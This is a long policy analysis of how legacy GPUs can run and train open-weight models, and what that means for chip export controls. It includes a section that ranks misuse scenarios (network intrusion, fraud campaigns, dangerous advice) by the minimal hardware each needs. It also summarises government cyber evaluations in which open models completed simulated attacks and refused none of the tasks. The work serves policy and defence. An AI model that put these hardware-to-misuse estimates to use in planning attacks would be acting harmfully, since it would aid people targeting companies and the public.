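| 8,000 | 20 billion | 5,900 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 1,800 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 150 |

Epoch AI required at least 35 tokens a second for each user. At exactly that speed, the chips could run between 14 million and 570 million sessions. Even the low end is several times what the surviving A100s and A800s could run.

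With the longest inputs, the estimate per new GPU is about the same as the 154 tokens a second that yobo2u measured per A800. This doesn't mean the chips are equally fast, because Kimi K2.6 uses more than twice as many active parameters as V4-Flash and has a much larger cache, and Epoch AI's calculation includes all the computation needed to read every input. Choosing an efficient model and reusing cached input can make up much of an old chip's disadvantage, but the owner of a GB300 can also use both methods.

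### Why a session is not a worker

200,000 sessions may do the work of fewer than 200,000 people, even though each session runs all day and can write faster than a person can think. Any such conversion is very uncertain. Epoch AI separately estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware in 2025 to run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, and converted tokens into workdays in two ways. The first used the speed at which people think, about 380 words a minute or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. By that measure, GPT-5 did the work of 80 million people. The second used software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a full workday, so by this measure it did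 the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

The next table applies both methods to the two cases for 100,000 old GPUs.

| | V4-Flash, 200,000 sessions | Kimi K3, 12,500 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a day | 1.3 trillion | 3.8 billion |
| Workers, by thinking speed | 5.5 million | 16,000 |
| Workers, by software tasks | 170,000–1.7 million | 470–4,700 |

The second method is more realistic for agents because it counts the tokens they need to complete a task. But it assumes that V4-Flash and K3 need as many tokens as GPT-5 did, and that they succeed. V4-Flash's July version failed almost half the tasks in DeepSWE, so someone would have to find and discard the failures. A weaker model can also fail at a task no matter how many tokens it uses, and running more copies doesn't help if they all lack the same skill.

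Epoch AI likewise cautions that its figure of 7 million digital workers applies only to tasks that AI can already do, and that they could not take over the jobs of 7 million people. Agents also need ordinary processors to run their tools. AgentPerf only simulates the tool delays, so its results leave out the processors that 200,000 coding agents would need.

### What the electricity costs

Artificial Analysis published the first AgentPerf results in June 2026. Nvidia said on its blog that the GB300 ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. In a more detailed post, Nvidia gave figures of 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200, or about 24 times as many. Forkast, a news site, reported 91,507 for the GB300 with a slower speed target.

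The comparison probably favours the GB300, because Nvidia's engineers supplied its settings, while Artificial Analysis chose the H200's and warned that those settings might leave more room for improvement (*First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026).

The results also count only the power that the GPUs draw, not other processors, networking or cooling. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre's computing equipment needs 1,472 watts for each H100 or H200 and 2,258 for each B300. At those figures, the H200 supports about 950 agents per megawatt and the GB300 about 25,000, so the ratio between them rises slightly, to 27.

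Larger models widen the gap. Nvidia reports that on AgentX, a similar benchmark by SemiAnalysis, the GB300 produced up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as the H200 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and about 80 times as much with Kimi K3. K3 needs more than one H200 server, whereas a GB300 rack connects 72 GPUs with fast links.

Nobody appears to have published an AgentPerf result for the A100, but its electricity cost is easy to estimate. The chip's power limit is 400 watts, and a data centre typically draws about twice the combined limit of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. For 100,000 A100s:

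100,000 × 400 W × 2 = 80 MW

80 MW × 8,760 hours = 700,800 MWh a year

At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $56 million a year. It would cost $35 million at 5 cents and $105 million at 15 cents. At 8 cents, the electricity costs $280 a year for each of the 200,000 V4-Flash sessions, or about 12 cents per million output tokens.

Kimi K3 costs far more to run this way. Hyperstack's H100s were plug-in cards with a limit of 350 watts, so 100,000 of them would need about 70 MW and $49 million of electricity a year. That comes to about $3,900 a year for each of the 12,500 sessions, or about $36 per million output tokens. GMI Cloud lists K3's price through an online service at $15 per million, so the electricity alone would cost more than twice as much as buying the tokens.

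### When an owner would run old chips anyway

A company that can buy new chips has good reason to replace H200s. One GB300 does the work of 41 H200s, according to the AgentPerf figures. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 41 H200s use about $40,000 of electricity a year and the GB300 about $2,000. Apple reportedly paid $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU for complete GB300 racks, so the electricity savings would cover the purchase price in about 16 months. If better software doubled the number of agents each H200 could run, covering the price would take nearly three years.

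A Chinese company that can't buy new chips will keep using the H20s or A800s it already owns if the work is worth more than the electricity. Scarcity also keeps old GPUs in use elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold. This gap lets owners of old GPUs charge enough to cover their running costs.

Electricity matters even less to a small operator. One server with eight A100s runs 16 V4-Flash sessions and draws about 6.4 kilowatts, including overheads. Its electricity costs about $4,500 a year, or $12 a day. An owner who wants to keep the work private, or to use an altered model that no online service would host, could easily accept that cost.

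Large fleets are harder to run unnoticed. A fleet of 100,000 A100s needs 80 MW, more than the 70 MW that CoreWeave reported for its entire business at the end of 2023. The owner would need a grid connection of that size or have to spread the servers over many sites, which is possible with V4-Flash.

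## Which kinds of misuse old hardware can support

Someone who wants dangerous advice needs only one session, which a slow home machine can provide. A thousand agents working around the clock need hundreds of data-centre GPUs. The table ranks four kinds of misuse by how much text a model would have to write. The volumes for advice, messages and long-running agents are assumptions. The volume for a network attack is an upper limit calculated from a UK government test described below.

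| Misuse | Output tokens | Sessions at once | Smallest machine that would do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to one person | 1 million | 1 | Used Xeon server with 256 GB, running V4-Flash at 2 bits | 19 hours |
| One attack on a small company network | up to 2.8 million | 1 | Four Mac Studios running Kimi K3.1 Pro | up to 53 hours |
| A million short messages for fraud or propaganda | 200 million | 1 | One V100 running a model of about 30 billion parameters | 3 to 6 weeks |
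| A thousand agents working for a month | 200 billion | 1,000 | 63 servers with eight A800s each, running V4-Flash | 30 days |

Writing the messages takes far more tokens than the attack, but a much weaker model can probably do it, so a cheaper machine would be enough. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it should run at the speeds testers measured for K3.

### Patient users and fast defenders

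A million tokens is enough for 100 answers with about 10,000 tokens of reasoning each. Four Macs ran Kimi K3 at 14.7 tokens a second, and a home server with two gaming cards ran it at about 4:

1,000,000 / 14.7 = 68,000 seconds, or 19 hours

1,000,000 / 4 = 250,000 seconds, or 69 hours

For a person who has months to plan, the difference is a minor inconvenience. The used Xeon server in the table cost about $2,200 and is as fast as the Macs, but it runs a smaller model, and the 2-bit weights make that model less reliable.

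The same speeds are a severe handicap against an alert defender. An agent that writes 4 tokens a second can complete at most 96 turns of 150 tokens in an hour, and fewer if it also spends time reading. At 331 tokens a second, the best published speed for K3 on eight GB300s, it could complete nearly 8,000. A security team that notices an intrusion and cuts it off within the hour would stop the slow agent near the start of its work, but the agent may still finish if nobody is watching the network.

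Fraud that depends on conversation needs quick replies but not many tokens. A model that sends 10,000 people 20 replies a day of 100 tokens each would generate 20 million tokens a day, or 231 a second. That is about a fifth of what eight A800s produced with V4-Flash.

Long-running agents are the only use in the table that requires a large fleet of chips. At 77 tokens a second, each agent generates about 200 million tokens a month. Running a thousand agents on Kimi K3 in Hyperstack's set-up would take 8,000 H100s.

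### Cyber tests of open models

Government evaluators tested several of these models in 2026. The main source on Kimi K3 is UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The evaluators used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working exploit for each. They also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with network access and must complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

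| Model | ExploitBench score | Exploits that could run any code, out of 41 | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 | 11 | not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest US closed models | not given as a number | 20 on average | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

The network had no active defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty for the model. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

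AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The estimate rests mainly on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network, where it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older. CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind across five fields and estimated from a subset of tasks that it would solve 32% of a set of hard security challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

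K3.1 Pro is considerably stronger. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched a model that had represented the closed frontier in June. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results on three new simulated networks:

| Simulated network | K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
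| Small company with basic protections, attacker starts inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Similar network with patched machines, attacker starts outside | 1 of 10 | none |
| Well-secured network with no known way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

These networks had antivirus software but no defenders responding to attacks, and there were too few attempts for the small differences between the two models to mean much. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. Moonshot had said in October that it had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), but the model could still carry out complete attacks on two of the three networks.

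The security company Irregular ran K3 on its own machines. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular had tested to solve one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. In open-ended research on real software, which is harder, K3 made progress but produced no verified result.

### From a price to a running time

According to Faisal, each successful K3.1 Pro run cost about $42. AISI allowed up to 200 million tokens per attempt, most of which must be input that the agent rereads at every step. GMI Cloud lists K3's output at $15 per million tokens. If K3.1 Pro's output costs the same, the $42 paid for fewer than 2.8 million output tokens, since it also covered input.

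Four Macs would need up to 53 hours to write 2.8 million tokens, and the home server with gaming cards would need up to eight days. Reading doesn't raise these limits if the machine keeps its cache, because either machine processes a dollar's worth of new input faster than it writes a dollar's worth of output. Long contexts would slow both machines, though.

A model compressed to 2.4 bits per parameter, as K3 was on the Macs, may well succeed at the network attacks less often than 3 times in 10. No evaluator appears to have repeated the attacks with such a model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in FP8 on H200s and newer chips, and AISI used K3.1 Pro through an online service.

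### Biology tests of open models

Government evaluators have published much less about biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. SecureBio tested models on 398 prompts that a public model should refuse, and the most cautious open model refused fewer than half.

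The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the American developer Reflection, has the best recent comparison of models' knowledge. It covers 13 open models on SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which has 200 questions about routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Each question lists several statements, and a model scores only if it picks all the correct ones and no others. Kimi K3 scored 59.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 47.7% and the weakest model 43.2%. A score of 33% is enough to beat the median expert answering questions in their own field.

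A model running on one server with eight A800s can therefore score higher than most experts on this test. Reflection allowed up to 65,536 tokens per answer. Generating that many would take the server about five minutes and the slowest home machine running K3 about four and a half hours. But the questions concern ordinary laboratory work, and a good score doesn't show that the model could guide a beginner through an experiment.

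### Skill and materials

In trials, language models helped novices much more with answering biology questions than with doing laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to language models answered biology questions about four times as accurately as novices without access. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do real laboratory tasks with or without language models. Their best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, but the range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made no difference. The participants used models from mid-2025, and today's models may be better at teaching. Faster chips would not have improved the participants' manual skill or given them more practice.

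Materials are a separate barrier. According to a policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), denying information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly can't stop a state programme, which other governments have to deter. A lone attacker needs few tokens and a state can get plenty of computing, so a shortage of new chips would seldom stop either.

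Anyone sending a million scam or propaganda messages needs accounts that platforms don't close, and a fraudster also needs a way to collect the money. Banks and platforms can detect these accounts and payments without knowing what hardware generated the text.

### Documented misuse

The known cases of misuse with open models needed little hardware. In 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. Its maker said it was based on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. In 2025 another security company, ESET, found ransomware that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to write its code during an attack. Researchers at New York University then said it was their prototype, so this wasn't a criminal case, but it showed that a model that fits in 16 GB of memory was enough for this kind of attack.

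A more ambitious operation used a closed model, Claude. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, and noted that Claude sometimes invented results, which the attackers had to check. A state could have run an open model on its own chips, but the open models of the time were weaker.

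No report on these cases named a lack of GPUs as the obstacle. This is weak evidence, because misuse on private hardware leaves no logs with a provider, investigators may never learn which model an attacker used, and people who gave up for lack of hardware would not appear in the record. Still, prices suggest that a lack of GPUs is not the obstacle. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attack run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

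### Why scale could still matter

An attacker with a low success rate can compensate by making more attempts. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, as K3.1 Pro appeared to have against the second network, and attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. One set of four Macs would take up to seven weeks to make 22 attempts, or longer if failed attempts use more tokens than successful ones. 22 groups of eight GB300s could finish in under three hours. More chips also let an attacker try thousands of companies at once and pursue only those where the agent gets in.

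The same reasoning applies to skilled biologists. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that experts can use agents to test and revise far more designs than before, and that automated laboratories may eventually let models learn from their own experiments. People still do most of the physical work, so beyond some point extra agents only add to the designs waiting for laboratory work.

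Defenders also benefit from scale. A software company with new chips and the best closed models can search its own code for flaws continuously. Open models lag the best closed ones by several months, which gives the company time to fix those flaws before an open model can find them. Keeping attackers on old chips would widen this advantage, since the defender could run more agents than the attackers as well as better ones.

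This is a good argument against mass campaigns, but a much weaker one against a patient attacker with a single target. Repeated attempts set off repeated alerts, which AISI's tests didn't penalise, and they help less than a better model does. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into the well-secured network in every run they completed, while K3.1 Pro failed all 12 times. Twelve failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%, so K3.1 Pro might have succeeded with more attempts. According to Faisal, AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027. If they do, owners of old chips will gain more from downloading one than from a large increase in their computing power.

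The defender's advantage also helps only those who use it. Hugging Face fended off OpenAI models that tried to hack into it in 2026, but this took considerable effort and the help of open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Hugging Face has engineers who can do that work. A small firm with unpatched machines and nobody reading its alerts gains nothing from the GB300s in someone else's data centre. An agent generating 15 tokens a second may be fast enough to break into its systems.

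## How far old chips depend on models trained on new ones

An attacker with old chips gains more from downloading a better model than from adding hardware, so the danger depends partly, but only partly, on developers who train new models on new chips and publish them. Two leading open models were trained on chips that now count as legacy, and a large cluster of A100s could have trained others. But no such cluster could train a model that matches those the largest AI companies now train.

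### Pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro on A100s

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict trillions of tokens of text. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Pro learned from 33 trillion tokens. It has 49 billion active parameters, so the usual formula gives:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10^24 operations

At 40% of their advertised speed, 10,000 A100s would finish in about 90 days. Those 10,000 chips are between 1% and 2% of the A100s and A800s that may still work, and would draw about 8 MW. The electricity would cost about $1.4 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

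The next table repeats the calculation for other models. The last two rows use Epoch AI's estimates of training operations for closed models, which it labels speculative.

| Model | Operations | Days on 10,000 A100s at 40% | Days at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | 23 | 46 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 28 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 90 | 180 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 610 | 1,220 |
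| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 4,600 | 9,300 |

The 20% column is probably more realistic, because tuned training runs for large mixture-of-experts models reached only 21% to 35% of peak on newer chips. The links between servers might be just fast enough. DeepSeek calculates that for V4-Pro, each GB/s of link bandwidth supports 6.1 TFLOPS of arithmetic if the software overlaps communication with computation. An A100 running at 40% of its peak does 125 TFLOPS, so it needs about 20 GB/s. Each GPU in Nvidia's A100 servers has a 200-gigabit link, which carries 25 GB/s.

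The formula also leaves out attention. Based on V4-Pro's published settings, attention adds about 6% to the arithmetic for texts of 4,000 tokens, the length at which DeepSeek began training, and roughly doubles it for texts of a million tokens, the length at which DeepSeek finished. DeepSeek doesn't say how many tokens it trained on at each length.

Failed runs add to the computing needed for training. While training V4, DeepSeek encountered loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only for a while. To stop the spikes, DeepSeek chose experts using slightly older weights. This slowed training by about 20%, so the software did it only for a period after each spike. Moonshot reports in *Kimi K2* that its run had no spikes.

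The largest omission is probably research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. If experiments took only as much computing as the final run, developing V4-Pro would take 10,000 A100s a year at 20% utilization. Someone who copied DeepSeek's published design could skip many of those experiments but would still have to collect and clean 33 trillion tokens of text.

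### Which chips trained the leading open models

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to Tom's Hardware. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives the cost as $5.576 million, which at $2 per GPU-hour is 57 days on that cluster. InfoQ (2025) reported that Moonshot also used H800s for Kimi K2. Anyone who still has a similar cluster could therefore train a model of that class without new chips.

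Accounts differ on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Two months before V4's release, Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) cited a senior US official who said DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia. The official didn't say how the government knew. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips, and Tom's Hardware also named Ascend.

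EHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips* (2026) makes the narrower claim that DeepSeek had adapted V4 to run on Ascend. This has better support, since DeepSeek's technical report describes testing its communication software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. DeepSeek's model card (2026) doesn't name the training hardware.

Such gaps are common. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 open model releases against 24 criteria for pre-training disclosure. Only two releases met the criterion for training compute. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases. Outsiders therefore often can't tell whether an export control slowed a particular model.

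Open models may also depend on new chips indirectly, through distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that K3's weaker results in cybersecurity and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, calls the model "somewhat distilled". Neither offers direct evidence. If they are right, repeating K3's training on old chips would also require outputs from closed models that other companies trained on much larger clusters.

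### Larger flagships and better small models

The largest open models are outgrowing old machines. DeepSeek-V3 had 671 billion parameters in December 2024, and Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion in July 2026, a fourfold increase in 19 months. The number of 80 GB chips needed to hold each model at 4 bits rose from 5 to 18. Another fourfold increase at the same pace would bring a flagship model to nearly 12 trillion parameters in early 2028. At 4 bits it would take up 5.8 TB, almost three times the combined memory of the four Macs that ran K3.

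Some leading models have grown less. GLM-5.3 has 744 billion parameters and, at 4 bits, fits on one server with eight A100s. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that it was the top open model on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities in October 2026.

Small models keep catching up with older large ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming GPU costing less than $2,500, the RTX 5090, could run models that matched the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, the same as the larger version of the V100. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so their real lag behind the best models may be somewhat longer.

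DeepSeek-V4-Flash shows the same pattern at server scale. DeepSeek compared V4-Flash's base model, before any post-training, with the base models of V4-Pro and V3.2. V3.2 came out only about five months before V4-Flash but is the same size as V3.

| Test | V3.2, 671B | V4-Flash, 284B | V4-Pro, 1.6T |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
| LongBench-V2, long texts | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 |
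| HumanEval, short programs | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 |
| BigCodeBench, practical programming | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |
| MATH, competition problems | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 |
| SimpleQA Verified, short factual questions | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |

V4-Flash scored higher than V3.2 on 17 of the 24 tests, with about 40% of V3.2's total parameters and a third of its active ones. It should therefore be well ahead of DeepSeek's flagship from a year earlier, the May 2025 version of R1, which scores four points below V3.2 on Epoch AI's general index. With its longest reasoning, V4-Flash performed about as well on reasoning tasks as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, closed models released four to five months earlier.

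V4-Flash is smaller than V4-Pro and can store fewer facts, which shows in the bottom row of the table. Reasoning for longer doesn't recover a fact the model never learned, but a search tool can supply many of the missing facts.

An owner whose machine is too small for the newest flagship model can therefore expect to run a comparable one later, often within about a year. Running costs also fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with frontier models fell by a factor of five to ten each year, partly because of better hardware and partly because of better algorithms, which also help old chips.

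### How far open models trail closed ones

Recent estimates of the gap range from three to eight months, depending on the models and tests.

| Source | What it compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4*, April 2026 | V4-Pro, reasoning | 3–6 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4-Pro, five fields | 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models, general index | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, cybersecurity | 4–7 |
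| Zvi, July 2026 | Kimi K3 overall, his own guess | 6 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6–7 |

It isn't clear whether the gap is narrowing. AISI found that it had narrowed in cybersecurity since 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap rose from three months to four. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American policymakers had taken comfort in a 6-to-12-month lead over China until Kimi K3 came out.

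A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponds to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Zvi similarly writes that K3 lags by fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

### The case for controlling new chips

Access to new chips largely determines who can train the next frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that each of five leading American developers used the equivalent of 0.6 to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Ten thousand A100s are equivalent to about 3,200 H100s. All the A100s and A800s that Nvidia has sold since 2022 are equivalent to about 320,000 H100s, roughly half of what the smallest of the five developers used. H100s are far more numerous, but the largest American technology companies own most of them.

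China's own chips haven't closed this gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, which belongs to SpaceX.

Still, a fixed cluster can train better models every year. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. If that rate holds, training a model equal to GPT-5 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations in August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release. At 40% utilization, 10,000 A100s could do that in a little over three months.

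The same rate gives a rough idea of how long a shortage of chips delays a developer:

delay in years = ln(reduction in computing) / ln(6)

Halving a developer's computing power would delay the developer by about five months, and a tenfold cut would delay it by about 15. The delay could be longer because a developer with fewer chips also runs fewer experiments and finds fewer improvements. It could be shorter if the developer copies published methods, distils a rival's model or rents chips abroad.

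Supporters of controls can also argue that chips limit how many people a model can serve. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after Kimi K3's launch because it was short of computing power, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Moonshot had trained the model and knew best how to run it. A similar shortage would also limit anyone who wanted to run very large numbers of agents.

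A third argument is that delaying open models helps defenders. AISI describes the gap between open and closed models as "a window for cyber defenders with access to the most capable closed systems". If chip controls lengthened that gap from six months to eleven, defenders would have almost twice as long to find and fix flaws before attackers could download a model able to exploit them.

Extra months help only if the fixes reach users in time. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had found ways to attack six Firefox releases by studying security fixes that developers had published but not yet shipped to users. Each exploit cost about $1,000 to produce and needed only one click from the victim. The published fixes revealed the flaws, so a larger lead for closed models would not have helped much.

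Supporters don't claim that controls stop every chip. Feldgoise told Tavenner in an interview that preventing smuggling completely would be impossible, and that the aim of enforcement was to "detect and disrupt large smuggling rings to reduce future diversion".

### The case for controlling weights and strengthening defences

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. AISI writes that "these options are lost permanently". AISI doesn't argue against chip controls, but people who think such controls come too late rely mainly on this point. They think governments should focus on whether developers release dangerous weights, what hosting companies do with them, and how well likely targets defend themselves. AISI points to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in basic security and AI-assisted defences.

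Smuggling adds to this case. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Less than 1% of that total would be enough to train a model like V4-Pro if the chips were H100s, because about 3,200 H100s have the same arithmetic speed as the 10,000 A100s in the V4-Pro calculation. Even if controls stopped 90% of smuggled chips, the rest would be enough for several such training runs, but not enough to compete with the largest American companies.

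Export controls may also have pushed Chinese developers towards designs that suit old chips. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites commentary that credits R1's low cost partly to engineering under those controls. But every developer benefits from lower costs, so DeepSeek might have built efficient models anyway.

Many companies also oppose early limits on releases. Genaiassembling reports that in July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive shared an open letter in which 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, supported open models and urged Congress not to restrict them prematurely. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because people who download them need chips to run them. If Congress followed the letter and didn't restrict chips either, it would have to rely on hosting companies and on the defences of potential targets.

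The two cases are compatible because they mostly concern different models. A chip control can delay a model that nobody has trained yet, but it can't stop an attacker who already has Kimi K3 on a set of Macs.

### If open releases stopped

If new open releases stopped, existing copies would remain. DeepSeek published V4's weights and code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them, so people could legally keep sharing them unless governments banned it.

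The models would become outdated in some respects. They wouldn't know about new software or recent events unless a search tool supplied the information. If closed models kept improving at the same pace, a four-month lag behind them would grow to 28 months after two years, less whatever the owners of open models gained by training them further.

Those gains could be large, as DeepSeek's July 2026 update to V4-Flash showed. Others can do this kind of work too. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* describes a run that updated all of V4-Pro's weights on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips.

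An owner could also continue pre-training from the existing weights to add newer knowledge. Training V4-Pro on one trillion more tokens would take 1,000 A100s about 55 days at 20% utilization, which is 1/33 of the compute needed to pre-train it from scratch. This probably wouldn't keep the model close to the frontier for long, because a model of fixed size can hold only a limited amount of knowledge.

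An old open model can still do harm after it falls behind closed models. A network with the same unpatched flaws would be as vulnerable to Kimi K3 in 2028 as it is now. The halt would also have to include almost every capable developer, in China as well as the United States, because a single new release would end it.

### What each policy could reach

The table compares four policies by what they could do about three situations.

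| Policy | Downloaded model on one old server | Large fleet of old chips | Next flagship model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release decisions | No effect | Limits which new models it can run | Can keep the weights private, but doesn't stop training |
| Registration of large existing clusters | Too small to register | Reveals lawful owners | Reveals training on registered clusters |
| Cloud customer checks | Only if rented | Only if rented | Only if rented |
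| Tracking of new chips | No effect | No effect unless the chips move | Can reveal diverted chips |

Of these policies, only release decisions could keep a future model off old chips altogether. A government would have to choose which models to examine. The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models above a threshold of 10^25 training operations, and the simple estimate for V4-Pro falls just below that. Epoch AI points out that any rule based on training compute must either cover a growing number of models or raise its threshold over time. Raising it would let dangerous models through, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability. Testing a model's abilities before release would avoid this problem, but takes more work.

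Registering existing clusters would work best against large operations. A threshold of 1,000 GPUs would cover a 10,000-A100 training cluster, which is also hard to hide because of its power use. It would miss the 504 A800s that could run a thousand V4-Flash agents and the 256 H100s on which ScienceOne-AI fine-tuned a DeepSeek model. Lowering the threshold to 256 would cover both, but also many universities and ordinary companies. No workable threshold would cover the single server that can undo a model's safeguards. An American or European register would also miss most of the 1.7 million A800s, H800s and H20s that Chinese customers bought legally.

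Cloud checks can cover old chips without anyone having to find or change them, because the provider already knows where they are and who pays for them. Hyperstack charged $64 an hour for the 32 H100s that ran Kimi K3, so checking the customer's identity would add little to the cost of a serious job. Checks would work much better for finding someone who rents 500 GPUs for a month than someone who needs eight for a day. The smaller customer could go to a provider that doesn't check, and someone who owns the machines avoids the checks entirely.

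Tracking under the Chip Security Act would start with chips exported or transferred after the requirement takes effect, so it would cover more chips over time. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued and no chips were retired, chips sold before the requirement took effect would make up 40% of the world's AI computing power after one year and 16% after two.

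The number of untracked chips wouldn't fall just because their share of all chips did. At the same growth rate, each year of delay would make that number about 2.5 times as large. If the requirement took effect in December 2027, the chips sold before it would include the 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, plus everything it sold in the next two years. Eight GB300s can run Kimi K3 at 111 tokens a second.
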